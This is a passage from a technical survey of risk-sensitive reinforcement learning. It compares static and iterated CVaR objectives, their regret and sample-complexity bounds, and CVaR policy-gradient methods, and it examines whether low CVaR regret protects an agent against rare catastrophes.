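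### When the model class leaves out the rare transition

A table can represent any transition probabilities, so the frequencies the robot observes at a junction converge to the true probabilities as it keeps visiting. The low-rank guarantees assume realizability. Zhao and colleagues do not analyse what happens when that assumption fails, so what follows is an inference from how their algorithm works.

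In the robot example, the next image comes from one of two basic distributions, corridors and stairwells. Suppose some actions that lead to a stairwell also make the robot fall with probability 0.001, which ends the delivery with a return of 0. Other actions lead to the same stairwells safely, so neither basic distribution can include the falls, and an exact model needs a third. A class with d = 2 can still predict about 99.9% of transitions correctly.

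A policy that takes such an action at each of ten steps falls in about 1% of episodes. If all other episodes return 1, its mean return is 0.99, and a model without falls predicts a mean of 1. At τ = 0.01, the same model predicts a CVaR of 1, but the true CVaR is about 0.004. More data cannot correct this error, because no candidate in F is right. In general, if even the best candidate differs from the truth by η in total variation at each step, its CVaR can be wrong by up to about Hη/τ, however long the agent learns.

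Maximum likelihood may also select the wrong candidate from a flawed class. Suppose one candidate gives falls a probability of one in a million instead of one in a thousand and is otherwise correct. Its average log-likelihood per transition is about 0.006 lower than the true model's. Another candidate has the right probability of falling but predicts that the lights will be on 56% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers its average by about 0.007. With enough data, maximum likelihood selects the first candidate, which makes falls a thousand times too rare, even though the lights have no effect on any delivery.

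The bound is smaller when d is small. Going from two basic distributions to three multiplies d⁴ by about five, and a designer who looks for the smallest d that fits the data well will tend to drop the rarest distribution first. Exploration does not reliably reveal this mistake, because if the learned features don't distinguish the actions that cause falls from the safe ones, ELA's bonus shrinks for both.

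Running the finished policy and computing the CVaR of its actual returns is one check that needs no model class. At τ = 0.01 and an accuracy of 0.1, this takes on the order of 10,000 episodes, regardless of S and d. For the policy above, about 100 of those episodes would end in a fall.

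## What changes if risk is controlled at every step?

An agent that maximises static CVaR may take a large risk at one step if the return of the whole episode stays acceptable. Iterated CVaR instead measures risk again at every step, over the rewards still to come. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) bounds the regret of learning with this objective in tabular problems. The agent no longer needs a budget, but the number of episodes needed to learn can grow exponentially with the horizon.

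### A recursion without a budget

Iterated CVaR replaces the mean in the ordinary Bellman equations with a CVaR. Let V_h(s) be the highest value the agent can achieve from step h onwards, with V_{H+1}(s) = 0. Then

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + CVaR(V_{h+1}(s′)),

V_h(s) = max over a of Q_h(s, a),

where the CVaR averages V_{h+1} over the worst fraction τ of next states s′. Adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the CVaR, so rewards already collected can't change which action is best. The agent therefore needs to know only the step and the state.

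Planning with risk controlled at every step takes little longer than planning for the mean, because the only extra work is sorting the next states by value. For the delivery robot with 200 junctions, it takes about 6 × 10¹¹ operations over 10,000 episodes, compared with 8 × 10¹⁴ for static CVaR with a grid of budgets.

Suppose τ = 0.1 and the robot can take either a direct route or a detour that always returns 0.5. On the direct route, a cart blocks the corridor with probability 0.1. If it does, the robot hits the cart with probability 0.1. The return is 0 after a collision and 1 otherwise, so 1% of episodes on the direct route return 0.

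The direct route has a static CVaR of 0.9, the same as the earlier risky action with a 1% chance of failure, so the robot takes it. With iterated CVaR, the robot works backwards. Once a cart is in the way, the worst tenth of outcomes are all collisions, so that state is worth 0. One step earlier, the worst tenth of next states are all blocked corridors, so the direct route is also worth 0 and the robot takes the detour.

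The formula for CVaR as a worst case over models explains the difference. Under static CVaR, an adversary can multiply the probability of a whole path by at most 1/τ, which raises the chance of a collision from 1% to 10%. Under iterated CVaR, the adversary can apply the full factor at every step, so it makes the cart certain to appear and the robot certain to hit it.

Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, use this to rewrite the problem as a robust MDP. The agent maximises its mean return under the worst transition probabilities P̄ that satisfy

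P̄(s′ | s, a) ≤ P(s′ | s, a)/τ

for every next state. The limits for different states and actions are independent, so a large error at one junction leaves the adversary just as free at the next. Unlike static CVaR, iterated CVaR therefore protects the mean return against a model that is wrong everywhere at once.

### Caution compounds over the episode

Suppose that at each of ten steps the agent independently earns 0.1 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. Its mean return is 0.9 and its static CVaR at τ = 0.1 is about 0.72. Its iterated CVaR is 0, because the worst tenth of outcomes at each step earn nothing. An episode returns 0 only if the agent earns nothing at all ten steps, which happens once in ten billion episodes.

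The value also depends on how finely the designer divides time. If the robot found out in a single step whether it would collide, and the probability of collision were 0.01, the iterated CVaR of the direct route would be 0.9. Splitting the same risk into two steps, a blocked corridor and then a collision, lowers the iterated CVaR to 0.

So the same τ means different things in the two objectives. Keeping the total weight on any path below 10 over ten random steps requires a τ of about 0.79 at each step. For a given policy, iterated CVaR with that tolerance is never lower than static CVaR with τ = 0.1, because its adversary has fewer options.

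### Which objective to prefer

Du and colleagues recommend static CVaR for finance, where a bad outcome costs money but is not fatal, and iterated CVaR for tasks where the agent must never enter certain states. Their example is an unmanned helicopter whose sensors or controls may fail at any moment. Its policy should ensure that a failure never leads to a crash, however well the flight has gone so far.

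Static CVaR can make an agent careless, because an agent that has earned its starting budget has no reason to protect later rewards. Under iterated CVaR, the agent's incentive to be careful in a given state doesn't depend on what it has already earned. It also has no reason to abandon its plan if it solves the problem again halfway through an episode.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) points out, however, that caution at every step can be excessive in some applications. It can also produce worse decisions about the catastrophe the designer fears. In the corridor example, the direct route has an iterated CVaR of 0, the same as a route on which the robot always collides. If the second route paid 0.01 before the collision, an agent with only these two options would choose it and collide in every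 episode instead of 1% of them. Static CVaR also fails to distinguish the direct route from certain collision once the chance of a collision reaches τ, but in this example iterated CVaR fails to do so once the chance reaches τ².

Iterated CVaR is also not always more cautious than static CVaR. Suppose that half of all episodes enter a poor branch and return 0.1. The other half enter a rich branch and return 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. At τ = 0.5 the rich branch has a CVaR of 0.2, so the worst half of next states is the poor branch and the iterated CVaR from the start is 0.1. It would still be 0.1 if the rich branch never returned 0. The static CVaR is 0.06 and would rise to 0.1 in that case.

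Regret measures values only from the starting state, so a policy that fails needlessly in the rich branch can have zero regret under iterated CVaR, even though 20% of all episodes return 0. The recursion does require the agent to choose well in that branch, but a regret bound does not guarantee that it has learned to.

### Why the horizon enters the exponent

Du and colleagues' algorithm, ICVaR-RM, counts transitions, plans backwards with the recursion and adds a bonus of (H/τ)√(L/N) to the value of each action. N is the number of visits and L a logarithm. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and H. Apart from logarithms, the regret is at most of order

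min{ 1/√w_min, 1/√(τ^(H−1)) } · HS√(HAK)/τ.

Here w_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which any policy visits any state at any step.

The minimum arises because the states that affect the CVaR can be ones the agent rarely visits. Raising the estimated value of a next state affects the CVaR only through that state's weight in the worst fraction τ of next states. Applying this at every step shows that the gap in an episode is at most the sum of the bonuses along an imagined episode that always moves to the worst fraction τ of next states. But the agent collects its data in real episodes, and each transition in the imagined episode can make a next state up to 1/τ times as likely as it really is. After H − 1 transitions, the imagined episode can therefore visit a state up to 1/τ^(H−1) times as often as real episodes do.

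Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts the square root of this ratio in the regret bound. The bonus contributes another factor of 1/τ, so the regret bound scales as τ^(−(H+1)/2). The corresponding bound on the number of episodes has a factor of 1/τ^(H+1), which is 10¹¹ for τ = 0.1 and H = 10. The leading term for static CVaR has a factor of only 10.

The w_min term in the minimum reduces the number of episodes if no reachable state is very rare. With w_min = 0.01, the factor in that number falls from 10¹¹ to 10⁴. But w_min is often tiny. If every move has a 5% chance of slipping to a particular wrong junction, and some policy reaches a junction only after nine such slips, w_min is at most 2 × 10⁻¹², and the limit based on τ is then the smaller one.

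A chain of states shows that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. From each state in the chain, the agent moves to the next with probability τ and otherwise to a safe state with high rewards. At the last state, it must choose among actions whose outcomes it doesn't know. Continuing along the chain is always the worst fraction τ of outcomes, so the value at the start depends entirely on the choice at the end. With τ = 0.1 and nine states in the chain, the agent reaches that choice on average once in 100 million episodes. Until it learns which action is best, every episode adds to its regret, even if it moves to safety from the first state.

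Under static CVaR, the same choice hardly matters, because an event with probability 10⁻⁸ can change the CVaR at τ = 0.1 by at most 10⁻⁷ of the range of returns. The exponential factor therefore comes from controlling risk at every step, which makes decisions in very rare states as important as those in common ones.

Du and colleagues use chains of this kind to derive a lower bound of order √(AK/τ^(H−1)). In another version, the probability of moving along the chain is larger than τ, and the lower bound is of order H√(AK/(τ·w_min)). Their upper bound matches the lower bounds in its growth with K, but has larger powers of S and H.

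### Linear and general function classes

Generalising across states removes S from the bound but leaves the exponent. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, study linear mixture MDPs, in which

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s′, s, a)⟩.

The agent knows φ and has to learn only the d numbers in θ, separately for each step. For example, an engineer may have d simulators of a building and know that the building's actual behaviour is a weighted blend of them. In the low-rank MDPs studied for static CVaR, the agent must also learn the features, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

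CVaR is not a linear function of θ, but the expected shortfall below a fixed threshold x is. The algorithm, ICVaR-L, therefore fits θ by regression to the shortfalls (x − V̂(s′))⁺, where V̂ is the current estimate of the next state's value. For each transition, it picks the threshold at which its prediction is most uncertain, so that in time it learns about all of them. To plan, it takes the best threshold on a fine grid and adds a bonus for uncertainty about θ. Its regret is at most

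Õ( √(τ^−(H+1) (d²H⁴ + dH⁶) K) ).

Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d(H − n)√(K/τⁿ) for a chain of n links, where n can be as large as H − 1. Their abstract gives the exponent as H + 1 for this bound too, but the theorem supports only H − 1. At τ = 0.1 and H = 10, a factor of 10⁹ in the number of episodes is therefore unavoidable in the worst case, while the corresponding factor in the upper bound is 10¹¹.

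A second algorithm, ICVaR-G, works with any class of candidate transition models that contains the true one. It keeps the candidates that fit the data and plans with the most favourable of them. Its regret bound is Õ(√(τ^−(H+1) D H⁴ K)), where D is the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every candidate, multiplied by the eluder dimension of the class. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the earlier predictions never determine the next one.

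*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) bounds the regret for a different family of risk measures applied at every step. At each step, the agent draws N possible next states, computes a risk measure from their values and continues from one of the states at random. The objective is the average result of this calculation, for example the average of the worst value among N draws. If the risk is linear in d known features and N is at least 2, the regret over K episodes of H steps is of order d^(3/2) H N^(H−1) √K. Even with N = 2 and H = 10, the factor N^(H−1) is 512. Because the regret grows with √K, this factor multiplies the number of episodes the bound requires for a given average regret by 512², or about 260,000.

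In their proof, the base of the exponent is the largest factor by which the risk measure can reweight an outcome at one step. For CVaR applied to the N values, this factor is at most the smaller of N and 1/τ. When outcomes are costs and the measure is the mean plus κ times the average excess above the mean, the factor is at most 1 + κ. With κ = 0.1, that bound compounds to only about 2.4 over nine transitions. Controlling risk at every step therefore need not make learning much harder if the measure is only mildly risk-averse at each step.

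### What a simulator changes

Deng and colleagues remove the exponent by giving the agent a simulator. Their episodes never end. Instead, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, and 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. With γ = 0.9 it is 10. As in Chávez and Li's method, the agent draws N samples for every state-action pair and plans in the estimated model, here by applying the recursion until the values settle. The total number of samples that suffices is of order

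SA/((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²),

apart from logarithms.

The exponent disappears because the simulator makes the estimates equally accurate everywhere. CVaR is an average of next-state values with weights that add up to 1. If every next-state value is wrong by at most e, the CVaR is also wrong by at most e, however much weight it puts on rare states. Discounting shrinks the error by a factor of γ at each step, so the total error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the single-step error. The single-step error is of order 1/((1 − γ)τ√N), and solving for N gives the bound. The guarantee also covers every starting state, including those in the rich branch, which regret does not account for.

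The table compares guarantees for S = 100, A = 10, τ = 0.1, either H = 10 or γ = 0.9, and an error of one tenth of the range of returns. It omits constants and logarithms and counts ten simulator queries as one episode. The row for linear mixtures uses d = 10.

| Objective and setting | Factor from τ | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, tabular, leading term only | 10 | 10⁶ |
| Iterated CVaR, tabular, real episodes (Du and colleagues) | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁹ |
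| Iterated CVaR, linear mixture, real episodes (Chen and colleagues) | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁸ |
| Iterated CVaR, tabular, simulator (Deng and colleagues) | 100 | 10⁸ |

Deng and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (1 − γτ)SA/((1 − γ)⁴τε²). For a constant τ below 1, it matches their upper bound except in its dependence on τ. When τ is at least γ, both bounds fall to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), the rate for the mean, because the adversary can change the probabilities so little that the variance argument for the mean still works. With γ = 0.9, however, τ must be at least 0.9, which is only slightly risk-averse.

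### Is the dependence on τ steeper than for static CVaR?

Between Deng and colleagues' bounds there remains a gap of about 1/τ when τ is small. Mortensen and Talebi study recursive OCEs, which apply an optimized certainty equivalent at every step, and state a lower bound for CVaR of order

SA/((1 − γ)²τ²ε²).

With γ = 0.9, this exceeds the earlier lower bound once τ is below about 0.01. If the new bound is right, a small tolerance requires more samples under iterated CVaR than under static CVaR, even with a simulator, because the leading term for static CVaR grows only like 1/τ.

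But the stated rate conflicts with a simple upper bound. As Wang and colleagues showed for bandits, N samples determine the CVaR of a bounded quantity to within about 1/√(τN) of its range. Applied to the optimal next-state values, which don't depend on the data, this gives a single-step error of order 1/((1 − γ)√(τN)). Adding up the errors over time multiplies this by at most 1/(1 − γ), and choosing actions from the estimated values costs at most another factor of 2/(1 − γ). For small ε, about

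SA/((1 − γ)⁶τε²)

samples are therefore enough to find a near-optimal policy. For a fixed γ, this number is smaller than the stated lower bound once τ is small enough, whatever the constants.

Mortensen and Talebi's hard problems have two outcomes, good and bad. CVaR responds to the probability of the bad outcome only while that probability is below τ, and in that range the variance of one sample is at most about τ(1 − τ). Their general formula uses 1 − τ² instead, so the rate of 1/τ² appears to be a mistake unless the constant in their bound depends on τ. If it is a mistake, the right dependence with a simulator and a fixed γ is 1/τ, as in Deng and colleagues' lower bound and in the static case. The much steeper dependence in real episodes comes from the difficulty of reaching the rare states.

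### Worst-path learning

Let p_min be the smallest nonzero transition probability in the problem. Once τ is at most p_min, the worst fraction τ of next states is simply the worst possible next state, and the recursion becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over possible s′ of V(s′).

The agent then maximises its return along the worst possible path. If every move slips with probability 0.05 or more, an agent with τ = 0.05 already plans as if it will slip in the worst direction every time. Static CVaR equals the worst return only when τ is no larger than the probability of the entire worst path.

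Worst-path learning needs little data, because the agent only has to know which transitions are possible. Deng and colleagues show that about SA/p_min samples are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary, up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on ε or γ, because the agent finds an exactly optimal policy once it has seen the worst next state of every state-action pair. With 1,000 pairs, p_min = 0.001 and a failure probability of 5%, about 9,900 samples of each pair are enough, or about 10 million in total.

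Without a simulator, Du and colleagues' algorithm MaxWP follows the policy whose worst path has the highest reward, based on the transitions it has seen so far. Missing a transition can only make an action look better than it is, so the agent keeps trying that action until the transition occurs. The algorithm therefore needs no exploration bonus, and its regret stops growing after a finite number of episodes. The bound on total regret is inversely proportional to the probability of reaching each state-action pair and to the probability of that pair's rarest transition.

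The agent can't tell from its data when it has reached that point, because a transition it has never seen may be impossible or just rare. Du and colleagues therefore leave open how to decide when to stop and return a policy. Mortensen and Talebi prove that no fixed number of samples lets an algorithm guarantee a near-optimal worst-case policy on every MDP. Deng and colleagues can give a guarantee only because they assume a value for p_min. If the designer assumes 0.001 but one dangerous transition has probability 0.0001, the 9,900 samples have a 37% chance of missing it.

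## What do policy-gradient and distributional methods guarantee?

The algorithms with the best bounds store tables or solve optimisation problems that are intractable for large networks. Researchers mostly train neural networks for CVaR with policy-gradient or distributional methods instead. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters in the direction that raises the CVaR. Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of returns and choose actions from it. Most of these methods are proven, at best, to reach a local optimum in the limit of unlimited data.

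### The gradient of CVaR

Suppose a network with parameters θ gives the probability π_θ(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The probability of an episode is the product of these action probabilities and the environment's own probabilities, which do not depend on θ. For the mean return R, this leads to the standard policy gradient,

∇E[R] = E[R · G], where G = Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_h | s_h), summed over the steps of the episode.

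The agent can estimate this by averaging R · G over a batch of episodes, without knowing the transition probabilities.

For CVaR, start from b − E[(b − R)⁺]/τ at its best b, the quantile q. Changing θ also moves q, but the expression is at its maximum in b, where its slope is zero, so a small move of q makes no difference. Differentiating with q held fixed gives

∇CVaR = E[(R − q) · G, counted only when R ≤ q] / τ.

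Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived this formula for continuous returns in a different way. Their estimator replaces q with the quantile of the batch. Subtracting q is essential because adding 100 to every return leaves the true gradient unchanged but would change a plain average of R · G over the worst episodes.

In a batch of 1,000 episodes at τ = 0.01, only ten have returns at or below the estimated quantile. The highest of these returns is the quantile estimate, so its R − q is zero, and only the other nine episodes contribute to the update. The formula's factor of 1/τ cancels the probability of landing in the tail, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, so the gradient does not grow to offset the smaller sample. Matching the accuracy of a mean gradient from 1,000 episodes therefore takes about 100,000 episodes, an increase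 by the same factor of 1/τ that appears in the leading term of the tabular bounds.

Tamar and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with this estimator converges to a local optimum, but they give no convergence rate. The proof requires continuous returns and batches that grow without limit, although they can grow as slowly as (log i)⁴ at update i. *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2014) proves convergence to local optima for related methods that combine the mean with CVaR.

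In a test on Tetris with τ = 0.05 and batches of 1,000 games, the CVaR gradient produced a policy with a lower average score but a higher CVaR than the ordinary gradient did. The CVaR policy avoided building deep wells, which earn many points when filled but can end the game. Both methods started from a policy already trained to maximise the mean score, and later work showed that this can matter a great deal.

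### When the gradient vanishes

Suppose a task returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent fails in 20% of episodes, and τ = 0.01. The worst 1% of episodes all return 0, so the quantile q is also 0. Every episode either has a return R above q or has R − q = 0, so the estimated gradient is exactly zero. The agent gets no signal for reducing its failure rate from 20% to 2%, because the CVaR is 0 at both rates.

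Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a tail barrier. If the worst fraction β of a policy's returns are all equal and β is greater than τ, an update can change the policy only when a batch happens to contain unusually few of these returns. The probability of this happening within n updates, with N episodes in each batch, is at most

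n · exp(−2N(β − τ)²).

For τ = 0.05, β = 0.25 and N = 400, the bound on the probability of escape is about one in 80 million after a million updates. Larger batches make escape less likely because they estimate the zero gradient more accurately. The bound is of little use when the barrier is only slightly wider than τ, since with β = 0.1 it exceeds 1 after eight updates.

Tamar and colleagues suggest adding a little smooth noise to discrete returns so that their theorem applies, but this doesn't remove the barrier in practice. If all failures return 0 plus noise, the worst 1% of episodes differ only in their noise, and the gradient is about as small as the noise.

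Even without a barrier, the CVaR gradient uses only the worst episodes. The factor R − q is never positive, so each update makes the actions in those episodes less likely. Greenberg and colleagues call this failure to learn from the best episodes "blindness to success".

### Sampling hard conditions more often

The CeSoR algorithm changes training in two ways. It starts with a risk tolerance of 1 and lowers it to τ over the first 80% of the updates, so early updates include successful episodes. It also draws most episodes under conditions that have recently led to bad returns. To correct for this, it weights each episode by the ratio of the condition's true probability to its probability in training. If a hazard is present in 20% of real episodes and 60% of training episodes, each training episode with the hazard gets a weight of one third.

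If the agent could sample exactly from the worst fraction τ of episodes, the variance of the gradient estimate would fall by at least a factor of 1/τ, which would offset all the extra data that a small tolerance requires. In practice the reduction is smaller, and it requires a designer who can control the conditions. The agent cannot sample a hazard more often if the designer has not included it among those conditions.

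Greenberg and colleagues tested the algorithm in a maze with a short path and a long one. On the short path, a guard is present in 20% of episodes and deducts 32 points on average. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to a total of 32. The long path has the higher CVaR at τ = 0.05. With the standard CVaR gradient, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In most batches, the agent reached neither the goal nor the guard in any of the worst 5% of episodes. These episodes all returned −32, so the gradient was zero.

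The agent learned the long path only with both the targeted sampling and the gradual schedule. With the targeted sampling alone, it remained blind to the long path, and with the gradual schedule alone, it learned the short path, which is best for the mean.

In a second test, a car had to follow an erratic driver who braked hard in about 4% of episodes. At τ = 0.01, CeSoR reduced the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the other methods. The standard CVaR gradient did worse on CVaR than an agent trained to optimise the mean. The third test was to allocate servers to user requests. The standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR learned to run five and add more when demand peaked.

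### Capping returns instead of discarding episodes

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps every episode but replaces its return R with min(R, C) for some cap C. As with the capped rewards in the augmented MDP, maximising the mean of min(R, C) minimises the expected shortfall from a starting budget of C. Therefore, if C is the τ-quantile of the best policy's return, every policy that maximises this mean is optimal for CVaR. In the task with returns of 0 and 1, a cap of 1 makes the objective the success rate, and the gradient no longer vanishes.

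Because the right cap is unknown at the start, the algorithm gradually moves the cap towards the quantile of the current policy's return, but never below a minimum set by the designer. This can keep the agent on a poor policy. In the earlier two-step example with τ = 0.75, the policy that always gambles has a quantile of 0.5. At that cap, both this policy and the better one, which gambles only after a first reward of 0, have an average capped return of 0.35, so maximising the capped return doesn't favour switching.

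Mead and colleagues tested return capping in a harder version of the guarded maze, with six training runs for each method. Capping found the best path in all six runs, while the plain CVaR gradient never reached the goal. A stronger version of the CVaR gradient, based on the PPO algorithm, found the best path twice, settled on the short path once and failed to reach the goal three times.

In the mazes, setting the minimum cap to the theoretically correct value gave worse results than setting it lower. With the higher cap, the agent settled on the short path before discovering the long one. The equivalence proof identifies the best policy for a given cap, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient ascent will find that policy.

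*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a quantile gradient to the ordinary CVaR gradient. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below τ, and a quantile, unlike CVaR, has a recursion that lets the algorithm learn from every transition. The algorithm can phase out the quantile gradient, so that training ends with the ordinary CVaR gradient and its local guarantee. It remains an open question whether the quantile gradient converges on its own for policies that see only the current state.

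One study compared methods on a maze, a lunar lander and an inverted pendulum, with ten runs each and only 20 episodes per update. At τ = 0.1, the plain CVaR gradient uses at most two of those episodes per update, and it failed in the maze. Return capping did not find the safe path in every maze run, even with the correct cap. The combined method found it every time, and in the lander task it was the only method that almost always landed on the side without the random bonus. These rankings come from small simulated tasks and depend on the set-up. In the paper that introduced return capping, it succeeded in every maze run, with much larger batches and a lower minimum cap.

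### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional methods learn several quantiles of the remaining return for each state or state-action pair. To learn the 0.1-quantile, for example, the network raises its estimate by 0.1 of a small step when a sampled outcome is higher, and lowers it by 0.9 of a step when the outcome is lower. These changes balance when a tenth of outcomes are lower. Each sampled outcome is the reward just received plus a random one of the next state's estimated quantiles, so every transition contributes, including those in successful episodes.

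With these estimates, the agent can choose the action whose remaining return has the highest CVaR. But this rule ignores the rewards already collected. Wang, Liang and colleagues built a two-step problem to show this flaw. The first reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that gives 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

| Policy at the second step | Returns and their probabilities | CVaR at τ = 0.25 |
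|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | 0 (⅛), 1 (⅛), 1.5 (⅜), 2.5 (⅜) | 0.50 |
| Always take the sure reward | 0.5 (½), 1.5 (½) | 0.50 |
| Gamble only after 0 | 0 (⅛), 1.5 (⅞) | 0.75 |

At the second step, the worst quarter of the gamble's outcomes are all 0, so the greedy agent always takes the sure reward and gets 0.5. Here the agent takes too little risk, whereas in the earlier two-step example it took too much. As before, choosing at random doesn't help a policy without memory.

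The greedy rule does not optimise iterated CVaR either, because it applies the risk measure to the full distribution of the remaining return, whereas iterated CVaR applies it to the CVaRs of the next states. Better estimates of the distribution therefore cannot correct the rule. Keramati and colleagues' 2020 method uses exploration to speed up distributional learning, which aims to reduce the amount of data needed but does not change the objective.

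Lim and Malik (2022) moved distributional learning into the augmented MDP so that the agent can respond to past rewards. According to Wang, Liang and colleagues, Lim and Malik's algorithm still assumes that some policy without memory is optimal, which is false in the problem above. Luo and Delage say that when such a policy does exist, the algorithm lets the agent recover optimal behaviour from its learned quantiles.

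### Global convergence with a budget

Wang, Liang and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee for a policy gradient in the augmented MDP. They assume that the return can take only a finite set B of values, which serve as the possible starting budgets. Training draws starting budgets uniformly from B and uses the same final reward as their optimistic reduction. After each update, the agent again picks the budget b that maximises b + V(b), where V(b) is now the current policy's expected final reward from that budget.

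The updates use the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in action probabilities rather than in parameters. When each combination of state, budget and action has its own parameter, an update multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Q is the expected final reward after that action, and η is a step size.

Existing theory for the mean bounds the policy's gap averaged over starting budgets. No gap is negative, so the gap at the best budget b* is at most |B| times this average. The agent's chosen budget scores at least as well as b*, so its CVaR gap has the same bound. With exact values of Q, the sum of the gaps over all updates is at most of order |B|H/τ, however long training lasts. For 101 possible returns, H = 10 and τ = 0.05, this guarantees an average gap of 0.1 across updates after about 200,000 updates,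 ignoring constants.

Unlike the earlier theorems for CVaR gradients, this result guarantees global convergence and gives a rate. Starting episodes from every budget also removes the tail barrier in the task with returns of 0 and 1, because episodes that start with a budget of 1 reward any reduction in failures. However, the figure of 200,000 is the number of updates, not episodes. If the agent must estimate values from data, the bound includes its estimation errors multiplied by |B|. The method does not explore deliberately, so it may never collect the data it needs about states its policy seldom reaches.

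The paper also states a theorem that a lower bound on the CVaR, the maximum of b + V(b) over B, improves at every update. The CVaR can still fall, since it may start well above this bound. The general form of the theorem requires only that V improves on average over the starting budgets. This is not enough, because V could still fall at the budget that maximises b + V(b). The natural policy gradient with exact values improves V at every budget, so in that case the lower bound does improve.

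In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, Han, Liu and Yu (2025) extend the augmented-state approach to a wider class of risk measures, including variance. Their algorithm trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. They bound the approximation error without requiring costs or transition probabilities to vary continuously with the state.

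In the two-step problem, Wang, Liang and colleagues' gradient method reached an average CVaR of 0.71 over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.08, and their optimistic method reached 0.75. They then trained neural networks with three standard policy-gradient algorithms in place of the natural gradient. All three levelled off at a policy without memory after about 2,000 steps, then reached the optimum of 0.75 after about 8,000. A network that receives the budget as an input may therefore stop improving for a while before it learns to use the budget.

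## What do the bounds promise an agent that must avoid rare catastrophes?

CVaR guarantees for tabular, model-class and policy-gradient methods all concern the average return over the worst fraction τ of episodes. A catastrophe much rarer than τ contributes little to that average, so an agent can have an excellent CVaR and still risk the catastrophe.

### Catastrophes rarer than τ

Suppose an episode returns 0 after a catastrophe and 1 otherwise, and the catastrophe has probability p below τ. The CVaR is then 1 − p/τ, as it was for the earlier risky action with a 1% chance of failure. At p = 0.0001 and τ = 0.05, this is 0.998. An agent maximising CVaR therefore prefers this gamble to a sure return of 0.9, although taking it in 10,000 episodes gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. The agent would still prefer the gamble if catastrophes were almost 50 times as frequent.

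| Risk tolerance τ | CVaR of the gamble at p = 0.0001 | Catastrophe rate at which the agent switches to the sure 0.9 | Episodes in the best leading term, relative to τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 1 in 200 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 500 |

Any τ below 0.001 corrects the ranking, so τ need not be as low as 0.0001. In general, the agent prefers a sure return of c once τ is below p/(1 − c). For a sure return of 0.5, τ would have to be below 0.0002.

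The factor of 500 applies to the leading term. Including the lower-order terms of Chen's bound raises the number of episodes needed for the guarantee in the tabular worked case from about 5 × 10⁸ to about 10¹². Both figures omit constants and logarithms.

These comparisons fix the accuracy ε of the CVaR, not the accuracy of the catastrophe rate. When returns are 0 or 1, a policy within ε of the best CVaR can have a catastrophe rate up to τε above the best. At τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, that allows one extra catastrophe every 200 episodes. A designer who wants the rate to be within x of the best needs ε = x/τ, which turns the leading term SA/(τε²) into SAτ/x². With x fixed, this term falls as τ falls, and the lower-order terms don't change because they depend only on the product τε, so a smaller τ doesn't increase these bounds.

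However, τ must stay above the catastrophe rate of the best policy. If even the best policy fails once in 5,000 episodes and τ = 0.0001, every policy that fails at least that often has a CVaR of 0. The agent then has zero regret whether it follows the best policy or one that always fails, so it has no reason to prefer the best one. A designer therefore can't tell how small τ can be without knowing how safe the task can be made.

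### Does low regret make exploration safe?

Wang and colleagues write that low CVaR regret "guarantees safe exploration". A good argument for this is that regret also counts the policies the agent plays only to gather information. If the regret is at most R, then at most 2R episodes use a policy whose CVaR is 0.5 or more below the best. Since R grows like √K, the share of such episodes among all K episodes shrinks towards zero.

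But R does not count disasters. Take τ = 0.05 and a best policy that always returns 1. A regret of 1,000 could come from any of the following:

- 1,000 episodes with policies that fail 5% of the time, for about 50 disasters
- 1,000 episodes with policies that always fail, for 1,000 disasters
- 500,000 episodes with policies that fail once in 10,000, for about 50 disasters

The first two cases have the same regret because both kinds of policy have a CVaR of 0. If returns are always 0 or 1, regret in mean return is a better measure, because it equals the expected number of disasters beyond the best policy's. Its best bound, √(SAK), is also smaller than √(SAK/τ). CVaR becomes useful when the dangerous action also offers a higher return, because that action may then have the higher mean.

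The algorithms also keep regret low by being optimistic, which leads the agent to try actions it knows little about. For example, Bernstein-UCB might choose between two arms, one that always returns 0.9 and one that always ends in catastrophe and returns 0. The second arm's score is just its bonus, so the agent keeps pulling that arm until the bonus falls to the safe arm's score. Over a million episodes with δ = 0.05, the published bonus leads to about 1,500 catastrophes at τ = 0.05 and about 260,000 at τ = 0.0001, even though the smaller τ makes the objective more cautious.

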